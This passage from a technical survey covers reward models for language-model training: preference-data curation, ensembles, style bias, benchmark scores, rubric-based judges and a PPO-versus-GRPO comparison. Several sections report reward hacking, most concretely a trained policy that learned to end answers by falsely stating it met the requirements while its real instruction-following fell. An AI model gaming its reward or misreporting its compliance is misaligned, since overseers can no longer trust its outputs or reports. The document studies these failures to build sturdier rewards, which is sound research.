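About two thirds of the gain came from the last step, so much of the benefit seems to come from checking the answers rather than from human taste, although Liu and colleagues conclude that human curation is crucial. The first gain of 0.4 points could be chance, because the groups contained different pairs and models trained on them before relabelling differed by up to 0.6 points. Labelling by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

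In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncurated pairs didn't improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Reversing the labels of the pairs that curation had rejected and adding them back raised it further. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs scored higher than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

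Models also learn different skills from different datasets. Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two preference collections, separately and together. One collection gave scores of 74.3 for factuality and 71.3 for focus, while the other gave 62.9 and 93.7. The overall average was 68.2 with both collections, compared with 63.5 and 66.7 with each alone.

### The starting model and the number of epochs

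A reward model inherits much of its ability from the language model it starts as. With the same combined data, Malik and colleagues got these RewardBench 2 averages, taking the best run for each starting model:

| Starting model | Average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction training | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after imitation training | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 76.1 |
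| Qwen 2.5 7B, before instruction training | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 |

Instruction training improved the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model by 7.9 points, more than twice the further gain from increasing the size to 70 billion parameters. The starting model's strengths in particular subjects also carried over to the reward model. The reward model built from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on mathematics, above the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's 69.9. Reward models also have a mild bias toward text from their own base model's family, which they rank higher than other reward models do.

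An epoch is one pass through the training data. Developers usually stop after one for fear that the reward model will memorise its pairs. Malik and colleagues tried up to three:

| Starting model and data | Learning rate | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000001 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu, Tulu data | 0.00002 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
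| Tulu, Skywork data | 0.000003 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen, Tulu data | 0.000003 | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch helped in four of the five settings, though by only 0.3 points in one of them, and a third epoch never improved on the second. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse.

### Ensembles and weight averaging

Another approach is to train several reward models on the same task and combine their scores. Suppose each model's error has variance $v$ and any two models' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $M$ scores then has an error variance of

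$$
v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)
$$

With a correlation of 0.5, five models reduce the variance to $0.6v$, and adding more models cannot reduce it below $0.5v$. An ensemble therefore does not correct a mistake that all its members share, such as a bias toward long answers learned from the same labels.

Disagreement between the members is also a useful warning. Suppose three models score a sound answer 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and a trick answer 2.0, −0.5 and 0.6. The trick answer has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.5, because one model greatly overrates it. If the trainer uses the lowest score instead, the sound answer ranks higher, with 0.4 against −0.5. Each model has its own arbitrary offset for every prompt, so the trainer must subtract each model's average score for that prompt before taking the minimum. Otherwise, the model with the lowest offset would always supply the minimum.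 Ensembles are an established baseline for newer defences against reward hacking, including the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

Running several large reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to average the weights of several models that started from the same network and run only the merged model. If training has moved the weights only a short way, the models' outputs change roughly in proportion to the changes in their weights, so the merged model's score is close to the average of the separate scores. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the originals, but its score can't show when they disagreed.

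### Separating substance from style

If the longer response wins 70% of the comparisons in a dataset, a reward model can predict 70% of the labels correctly from length alone. Training on pairs of equal length doesn't teach the model this shortcut, and training on pairs in which the longer response loses counteracts it.

RM-Bench measures how far a model relies on style. In its easy pairs the correct answer has the more elaborate style, in its normal pairs the styles match, and in its hard pairs the wrong answer is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on an earlier Skywork dataset of about 80,000 pairs as a starting point for its own work on removing bias. The table compares it with three of Skywork's models:

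| Starting model and data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, earlier Skywork data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, earlier Skywork data | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 26 million curated pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, 26 million curated pairs | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

On hard pairs, both models trained on the earlier data did worse than chance. Training the same Llama starting model on the new data instead raised accuracy on these pairs by 37 points. The new dataset was both cleaner and over 300 times larger, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing style cues. The Qwen model trained on the same data lost far more accuracy than the Llama model when style favored the worse response, so good data doesn't remove style bias equally from every model.

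### Scores since mid-2025

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2 in July 2025, seven points above the top model in the first table. It scored 66.2 on precise instructions, where Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.3. An experimental version also trained on the rejected pairs, with their labels reversed, scored 86.5.

Progress over the following year was slower. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) reported 85.0 for a 27-billion-parameter judge that follows a written procedure and chooses its own checks and tools. The same judge scored 81.1 without the procedure and 86.0 with extra material for each question. A small model that outputs one number was therefore still competitive with a larger one that reasons and runs code. But the only closed models in that comparison were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long superseded, so it is weak evidence of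 how well the leading models of 2026 can judge.

Averages from different papers are not always comparable. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties by a different rule, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) omits Ties altogether. Omitting it would raise the smallest Skywork model's average from 61.3 to 66.7 and lower the average of LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B, a judge that grades against written criteria, from 82.1 to 80.5. An average can also hide a large drop in one domain. When *VERA* adapted an 8-billion-parameter judge to users' general preferences, the judge's safety score fell from 81.4 to 50.4, but its overall average fell by less than two points.

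A high score on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee a better policy after training, which is a separate dispute.

### Where scoring is still weak

Newer tests examine tasks that RewardBench 2 doesn't cover. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of answers to 2,830 questions, in which one answer meets a particular user's stated needs and the other avoids them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer similar marks for general quality, but for meeting the user's needs they gave the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at most 75.9% accuracy in any of the three subject areas. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored between 67% and 72%.

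The models in the main test did not see the user's history, so they had no direct way to know what the user wanted. They probably beat chance partly because the rejected answers were also 0.3 to 0.7 points worse on general quality. The result shows a limit of the usual input more than a failure to learn, because a score that depends only on the prompt and response must be the same for two users who want different things. Ma and colleagues found that adding the history directly made standard reward models less accurate, so supplying it isn't a simple fix.

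Long documents are another weakness of reward models that output a single number. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on research reports that AI agents had compiled from the web, usually 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The reports being compared differed in length by no more than 10%, so favouring the longer one would help little. The best model that outputs a single number averaged 63.8%, and the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 78.9%. On simple pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly 68% of the time. The test may favour judges somewhat, because its reference rankings came from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and human checkers removed only the cases where they completely disagreed.

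Checking whether an agent has completed a task on a computer is also difficult. *OSReward* (2026) describes about 90% accuracy as a common working standard for a reward used in training. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 89.7%, and small open models were about 20 points behind.

Even the improvement on precise instructions looks less certain on another test. In IF-RewardBench, a model ranks several responses by how well they follow instructions, and its score measures agreement with the correct order, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Chen and colleagues report that Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.51. Ignoring ties, this means the models ordered pairs of responses correctly about 57% and 76% of the time, respectively.

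On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions with clear right answers, the 8-billion-parameter model in *Skywork-Reward-V2* beat o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting on knowledge (76.6% to 67.5%) and mathematics (89.3% to 87.5%), but lost on reasoning (75.5% to 89.8%) and programming (78.6% to 100%). This suggests that a single number is harder to get right on some tasks because a model that scores a response in one pass can recognise a familiar fact or result but cannot work through a program line by line.

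## Reward models that write judgements or grade against rubrics

A generative reward model, or judge, writes an assessment of a whole response before it gives a score or verdict, as StepWiser does for single steps. It can solve a maths problem itself and compare the answers, and it can write a longer assessment when a case is hard. Developers can change its criteria by editing its instructions, whereas a model that only outputs a number would need new comparisons and retraining.

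Judges take much more compute, because they write hundreds of tokens for each assessment, while a single-number model only has to read the response.

### Training a judge on its verdicts

Like StepWiser, a judge of whole responses can learn by reinforcement learning, provided that a program can tell whether its verdict is right. For most requests, nobody has an answer key showing which of two responses is better. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, got round this by making one response in each pair worse on purpose. They trained Llama judges with 8 and 70 billion parameters as follows:

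1. Take 17,000 real user requests and 5,000 maths problems, each with a good response.
2. Produce a worse response to each. For a user request, a language model alters the request and answers the altered version. For a maths problem, the worse response is a solution with the wrong final answer.
3. Show the judge each pair in both orders. It writes its reasoning and names the better response.
4. Give a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and update the judge with GRPO.

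The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a judge that guesses still earns half the maximum on average. A judge that always picks the first response does too, because each pair appears in both orders. A stricter version requires the right verdict in both orders, so this judge would earn no reward.

This bias is large in untrained judges. On JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model chose correctly 67.4% of the time with the responses in one order and 42.3% in the other. It was right in both orders for only 32.3% of pairs. Training raised that to 42.0%, and the stricter reward to 45.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that scores each response separately from 0 to 10 and earns the reward if the better response gets the higher score. It ranked 57.7% of pairs correctly and gave tied scores to 8.0%. Separate scores are also more practical for training a policy, because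 a group of 16 responses needs only 16 scores, while comparing every pair takes 120 verdicts, or 240 in both orders.

Small differences between these judges may be due to chance. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, the 8-billion-parameter judge's score fell from 48.3% to 42.0% on a test of 205 pairs and rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so rewards of 1 for right verdicts and −1 for wrong ones should produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. These changes are therefore noise if every verdict counted as either right or wrong.

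### What written reasoning adds

DeepSeek-GRM is another judge from 2025. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it writes its own principles for each case before judging. Whitehouse and colleagues compared it with J1 on a benchmark that has one set of pairs ranked by users and another in which an answer key determines the better response:

| Model | Preference pairs used in training | Human preferences | Correct answers |
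|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no judge training | none | 65.9% | 65.7% |
| EvalPlanner 70B, trained with DPO | 22,000 | 65.6% | 70.2% |
| J1 70B, trained with GRPO | 22,000 | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B | 237,000 | 64.7% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM 27B, 32 judgements combined | 237,000 | 67.2% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek's single-number model, 27B | 237,000 | 68.3% | 66.7% |

J1's training raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the test set where one answer was correct, but by only 0.4 points on the human-preference set. The training pairs may partly explain the difference, because spotting an answer to the wrong question is easier than choosing between two good answers. DeepSeek's single-number reward model beat DeepSeek's own judge on both sets, even when the judge combined 32 attempts, so writing a judgement before scoring does not guarantee a better reward.

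Repeating the judgement also improves accuracy only slightly. J1's overall accuracy was 69.6%, and a majority vote over 32 verdicts was right 70.4% of the time. If each verdict had an independent 69.6% chance of being right, the majority would have been right about 99% of the time. The gain is small because the judge repeats the same mistake on most of the pairs it gets wrong.

In *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the judge first classifies a request as reasoning or ordinary chat. For reasoning, it solves the problem before looking at the responses. For chat, it writes its own weighted criteria and compares the responses against them. The researchers trained the judge first to imitate stronger models' judgements, then by reinforcement learning on its verdicts. The best 32-billion-parameter version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best single-number model,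 which had 70 billion parameters. The lead came from RM-Bench, where RM-R1 scored 91.8% on maths and the previous best was 73%. On the first RewardBench, it scored four points below the single-number model.

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which outputs a single number, later overtook RM-R1 even on RM-Bench, averaging 92.8% compared with 83.9%. Skywork's curated training data can apparently make up for the lack of written reasoning, even on a test that includes maths and programming.

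### DeepSeek-V4's judge

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company has replaced single-number reward models with a judge. The developers first train a separate specialist for each area, such as mathematics, programming or instruction following, by imitation and then with GRPO. Rule-based verifiers and test cases still provide the reward where possible. For tasks that are hard to verify, the developers prepare rubric-guided training data, and the judge evaluates the policy's attempts.

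The policy grades its own responses, and reinforcement learning improves its writing and grading together. More than ten specialists then act as teachers for the final model through on-policy distillation.

DeepSeek-AI argues that the model's reasoning ability carries over to its grading, so the scores are robust and only a small, varied set of human labels is needed. It gives no figures for these claims. One benefit is that the judge improves as the policy does, without a second large network to train. The risk is that a policy that has learned something false may state it in a response and then, as the judge, mark it correct. Human labels can correct such errors only on the kinds of task they cover.

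### Grading against a rubric

A rubric replaces the general question of which response is better with a list of specific ones. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational testing. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned rubrics into a training reward. Each prompt $x$ has $k$ criteria with weights $w_j$. A judge decides whether response $y$ meets each one, giving $c_j = 1$ if it does and 0 if not, and the reward is

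$$
r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}
$$

With only one criterion, the weight cancels and the reward is $c_1$. If that criterion requires the final answer to match the known one, a program can check it, and the rubric is an ordinary verifier.

One of the paper's medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a total need of 780 mEq but recommends starting with about 150 mEq, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table applies four of the paper's seven criteria to two invented answers. Answer A correctly calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

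| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 4 | no | yes |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
| **Reward** | | **8/17 = 0.47** | **9/17 = 0.53** |

The risky answer scores almost as well as the cautious one, because in a weighted sum the points for good arithmetic can offset those lost for a bad recommendation. When Gunjal and colleagues trained with this formula, they used simpler weights of 1 for essential criteria and 0.7 for important ones. The first two criteria are essential and the others important, so both answers would score 0.5. The full rubric separates the two answers better, because another criterion penalises ignoring the danger of correcting too fast.

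### Testing rubrics as rewards

Gunjal and colleagues had language models, guided by reference answers, write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per prompt and using GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

In the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the response one rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the formula. The paper found this less brittle than fixed weights. It also needs only 16 assessments per prompt, while checking an average of 7.5 criteria separately takes 120. Compared with a judge that rated responses without a rubric, this version raised scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science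 questions. Four generic criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The smaller gain, on the multiple-choice questions, is the more independent evidence because those questions have fixed answers. HealthBench grades against rubrics, as training did, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

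In a second experiment, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the judges here gave a single rating:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference answer | 35.9% |
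| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer, without any rubric, achieved about two thirds of the total gain. According to the paper, even its weakest rubric method significantly beat this, but the lead was only 0.3 points. Apparently the same setup scored 35.9% in this test and 37.2% in another, so gaps of about a point may be due to chance, including the gap between rubrics written by people and those written by a model.

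Removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Rubrics helped most with the smallest judge. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the trained policy scored 26.7% with rubrics and 22.0% without. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it scored 27.9% and 25.3%, and with a 14-billion-parameter judge the difference was only 0.1 points.

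### Criteria that miss what matters

A policy trained against a rubric gets no reward for improving anything the rubric leaves out. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* cites evidence that policies exploit these gaps and the judge's mistakes, so a higher rubric score doesn't always mean a better response.

Even a complete rubric can miss how the parts of a response fit together. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, therefore combine the rubric score with a judge's overall rating, given without seeing the rubric, and the share of explicit rules, such as a word limit, that the response passes when a program checks them. Using all three raised a Qwen judge's average on RewardBench 2 from 80.0 to 85.1, and its score on precise instructions from 61.8 to 71.0. Training four policies on the combined reward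 raised their averages on writing and instruction benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points.

Training a model to write rubrics can also make them less complete. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write criteria from the request alone. On instruction-following prompts, its rubrics contained 47.2% of the criteria that experts had written. They then used reinforcement learning to reward rubrics that made the judge score the preferred response higher. The judge's average accuracy rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the share of expert criteria fell to 39.2%. General qualities such as accuracy replaced explicit requirements such as writing entirely in Spanish. Two responses often tie on a yes-or-no requirement, and ties earned no reward, whereas scores on graded qualities usually differ.

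### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric becomes less useful as the policy improves. Once every response in a group meets a criterion, that criterion no longer affects their advantages. Suppose that all the responses to the bicarbonate question meet the first three criteria and half of them also use the patient's blood values. That half receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0.82. Because GRPO magnifies small gaps in reward, it pushes the policy towards using blood values as strongly as it would towards giving a safe dose.

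Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, train a rubric writer alongside the policy. At each step, the policy writes several answers, the rubric writer produces several rubrics, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. An answer's reward is its average score. A rubric gets a higher reward if it spreads the answers' scores widely, covers varied criteria, resembles a reference rubric and helps the policy revise its answers. The revisions are also scored against the reference rubric, so the method still needs one.

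They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench and also tested it on other medical questions, conversation (MT-Bench, scored out of 10) and following instructions (FollowBench):

| | HealthBench Hard | Other medical questions | Conversation, second turn | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 23.8% | 45.7% | 6.4 | 38.8% |
| Fixed reference rubrics | 27.8% | 42.2% | 4.0 | 32.5% |
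| EvoRubrics | 36.6% | 60.5% | 7.1 | 53.9% |
| EvoRubrics without reference rubrics | 34.0% | 41.7% | 4.8 | 34.5% |

Fixed rubrics raised the policy's score on HealthBench, the benchmark it trained for, but lowered its scores on the other three. EvoRubrics raised all four scores, but without the reference rubrics, it did about as badly outside HealthBench as the fixed rubrics did. Changing the criteria is therefore not enough, and something also has to keep them tied to what people want.

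A rubric writer that was not trained during the run also beat the fixed rubrics, though by less, so part of the gain may come from averaging over several rubrics. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the lead on HealthBench Hard was smaller, 42.3% to 38.3%. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

### Leaving less to the judge

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, let the judge decide as little as possible. Their tasks involve questions about images. For a criterion that a program can check, such as the time on a clock, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the right answer. The language model doesn't see the right answer, so it can't supply that answer when the response omits one. A judge handles the remaining criteria without seeing the image, because it might otherwise work out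 the answer itself and give the response credit for it.

To test these precautions, Yu and colleagues made 1,000 faulty responses. With the right answers hidden, the judge gave undeserved credit to 11.5% of responses with no final answer and 18.0% of those designed to fool it. With the answers and images visible, the rates were 15.7% and 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary responses was nearly the same in both setups, at 95.0% and 94.6%, so an ordinary accuracy test would hardly show the weakness, even though a policy can find and exploit it thousands of times during training.

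Failing any essential criterion also sets the whole reward to zero, so extra details can't make up for a serious mistake. On the bicarbonate question, Answer A would get no credit for its arithmetic, but Answer B would also get zero because that rubric lists the formula as essential too. The rule works only if the criteria labelled essential are things a good answer needs, rather than details that merely appear in the reference answer.

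Depending on the training data, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than one trained with a verifier alone. Yu and colleagues also trained the model that does the extracting and judging. Imitating stronger models raised its accuracy on single criteria from 71.7% to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning brought it to 95.0%.

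### Judges that run code

Language models are poor at counting, even when the rubric contains the right rule. In one of Liu and Wang's examples, a response must use the letter "p" at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. The judge Rubric-ARM, which only reads the responses, preferred the one with 13 in every trial. Liu and Wang's own judge, ReVeR, wrote a short program to count the letters and chose correctly all six times.

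ReVeR scored 55.0% on the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, compared with 41.9% for the next-best model tested. The comparison left out Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, which had scored 66.2%. A reward model that outputs only a single number can evidently learn to recognise many broken rules without running any code.

The ability to check matters more once a policy starts training against the judge. Liu and Wang trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using Rubric-ARM for the reward. The policy learned to end some answers by stating that they met the requirements, which it did in 56 of 541 test responses, up from 1 before training. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Its score on Arena-Hard, where another language model compares whole answers, rose from 52.9 to 62.0, but most of that gain disappeared after adjustment for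 style.

Policies trained with ReVeR made such claims at most twice, and the best one raised the average score across all the tests from 53.9 to 57.4, while Rubric-ARM's policy lowered it to 51.8. The two judges differ in scoring method as well as tools, since ReVeR scores responses separately and Rubric-ARM compares them in pairs. A third judge, Rubric-RM, also compares pairs without running code, but its policy claimed compliance only once and averaged 55.1. A judge that doesn't run code can be fooled by such claims, but training against one doesn't always teach the policy to make them.

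## When a learned critic beats group comparison

The trainer has to choose a baseline for the score, whatever produces it. A critic is worth using only if the noise it removes outweighs the bias and overhead it adds. Some trials have favored PPO and others GRPO, but most used a single batch size. Wei and colleagues varied the batch size, the reliance on the critic and the task together in at least 1,200 runs, 96 of them with language models.

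Both methods maximised the same objective and trained on the same number of responses per update. The objective excludes any token whose probability has fallen below half, or risen above five times, its value when the token was sampled. This rule replaces PPO's clipping, so "PPO" in these runs means only that a critic supplied the advantages. The replacement also removes one common cause of PPO's collapses from the comparison.

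### Measuring the direction of an update

Bias or noise can make a batch gradient point the wrong way. Wei and colleagues look only at the gradient's direction, since its length has little effect on the updates made by optimisers such as AdamW. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

Let $g$ be the true policy gradient and $\mu$ the average of the estimates. The alignment $c$ is the cosine similarity between $\mu$ and $g$. The noise scale $\nu$ is the variance of a single response's gradient divided by $\|\mu\|^2$. Averaging $B$ responses divides the variance by $B$, so the mean squared length of the batch gradient is $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Its average component along $g$ is still $c\|\mu\|$. Dividing this component by the typical length gives an approximate similarity of

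$$
\mathbb{E}[\cos(\hat g_B, g)] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}
$$

In small batches the noise scale matters most. In very large ones the similarity approaches $c$, and further sampling can't raise it above that.

In an invented example, a critic gives $c = 0.6$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group average gives $c = 0.9$ and $\nu = 900$:

| Responses per update | Critic | Group average |
|---|---|---|
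| 16 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 540 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 4,096 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Setting the two expressions equal gives the batch size at which the group average overtakes the critic. If $r = (c_{\text{group}}/c_{\text{critic}})^2$, which is 2.25 here, that batch size is

$$
B^* = \frac{\nu_{\text{group}} - r\,\nu_{\text{critic}}}{r - 1} = \frac{900 - 2.25 \times 100}{2.25 - 1} = 540
$$

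Less bootstrapping changes the batch size at which the group average overtakes the critic. If the critic had $c = 0.85$ and $\nu = 300$, that batch size would be about 4,650. If the two alignments were equal and the critic had the lower noise scale, the critic would never fall behind.

The group average in the example has an alignment below 1 because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can slightly change the direction of the average gradient. Including a response's own reward in the group average only shortens the average gradient.

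### Why longer tasks are noisier

The simplest gradient estimate multiplies the reward by the sum of the gradients $X_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ over all $H$ actions. Given everything before it, each $X_t$ averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. The products of different actions' gradients therefore also average zero, and the squared length of the sum is, on average, the sum of the squared lengths. If each of these averages at most $C$ and the reward is between 0 and 1, the variance $V$ of the estimate satisfies

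$$
V \le \mathbb{E}\left\|\sum_{t=1}^{H} X_t\right\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\|X_t\|^2 \le CH, \qquad \nu \le \frac{CH}{\|g\|^2} - 1
$$

A task with ten times as many actions can therefore have ten times the variance. In the invented example, multiplying both noise scales by ten would move the crossover from 540 to 5,400. But this is an upper limit for an estimate with no baseline, so we can't use it to predict where PPO and GRPO will cross. The limit on the noise scale also grows faster than the task's length if the true gradient shrinks on longer tasks.

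Wei and colleagues measured the noise in two simulated control tasks, Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole and balances it, and HalfCheetah, where it moves a jointed runner forward. When they lengthened episodes from 5 actions to 200, GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 to 533 in Pendulum and from 144 to 4,032 in HalfCheetah. Most of the rise in Pendulum came between 5 and 25 actions.

### Results in the control tasks

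The control policies were small networks that received one reward at the end of each episode. PPO adapted λ to episode length, as VAPO does, with three values of α. At the first action, the final reward is weighted by about 0.00005 with α = 0.1, 0.14 with α = 0.5 and 0.51 with α = 1.5, so a higher α means less bootstrapping.

Wei and colleagues counted a method as ahead if its lead was more than twice the standard error over five seeds. The table gives the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead or PPO stopped leading:

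| Task | Actions | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 5 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum | 25 | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum | 200 | GRPO ahead at 65,536 | level at 65,536 | level at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | level from 16,384 | PPO still ahead at 16,384 |
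| HalfCheetah | 200 | level from 256 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 | PPO still ahead at 65,536 |

Longer episodes generally favoured the critic, as did reducing bootstrapping in large batches. PPO scored almost the same with λ = 1, which uses no bootstrapping, as with α = 1.5. So in these tasks, a critic used only as a baseline was enough to get the benefit.

To test the explanation, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes at fixed points in training. They measured $c$ and $\nu$ in batches of 65,536 and used the formula to predict the similarity in smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was always lower than GRPO's, and heavy bootstrapping lowered it further as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, the critic added bias without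 reducing the noise.

The effect of length may not fully carry over to text. The control critic received the reward accumulated so far, which makes the final score easier to predict as the episode goes on. A half-finished proof has no such running total. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that critics do worse on long reasoning because a model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so an unfinished response reveals little about the final reward. Greater length can therefore make a critic both more useful and harder to train.

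### Mathematics and terminal agents

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,000 problems with responses of up to 4,096 tokens. Average accuracy on five benchmarks, over three seeds, was as follows:

| Responses per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 42.4% | 43.0% | 41.5% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | 45.2% | 44.3% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.9% | 45.7% | 45.8% |
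| 256 | 46.5% | 46.0% | 47.3% | 47.2% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 46.3% | 48.1% | 47.9% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 46.9% | 48.2% | 48.1% |

The best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points in batches of 4 and by 1.9 in batches of 16. In batches of 1,024 or more, GRPO beat the heavily bootstrapped variant and was level with the other two. In batches of 4, GRPO had only two problems with two attempts at each. Even on a problem that the policy solves half the time, half of these two-attempt groups are uninformative, so part of GRPO's deficit at that batch size comes from the small groups.

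The second test trained Qwen3.5-4B as an agent that runs commands in a computer terminal, over as many as 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. Hidden tests on the final state of the machine set the reward. These are average scores on two terminal benchmarks:

| Attempts per update | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1% | 33.8% | 32.0% |
| 512 | 32.9% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | 38.9% | 39.1% | 38.5% |

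PPO's lead reached 5.9 points with batches of 512 and disappeared with batches of 2,048. Each figure comes from one training run. The published standard errors of 0.5 to 0.9 points reflect only the variation from retesting the finished model, and results from another training run could differ by more. On a separate set of 500 validation tasks, PPO also led at the two smaller batch sizes, but the ranking of the two α values reversed at both. The evidence that a critic helped is therefore stronger than the evidence for either value of α.

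PPO's critic also received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and a solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks. In mathematics, the informed critic explained 97% of the variance in rewards at the last token, compared with 53% for an ordinary one, but the trained policies' average scores on the five benchmarks were within 0.3 points of each other. Wei and colleagues didn't repeat this comparison on the terminal tasks, where the target state might help a critic much more.

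### Whether the critic pays for itself

In the terminal tasks, PPO with α = 0.5 and batches of 128 scored 33.8% after an estimated 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO with batches of 512 scored 32.9% after 342 GPU-hours. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours of critic pretraining, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all of it to this run would bring PPO to about 141 GPU-hours, still less than half of GRPO's total. Neither figure includes the processors that run the terminal sandboxes, which would add more to GRPO's compute because it made four times as many attempts.

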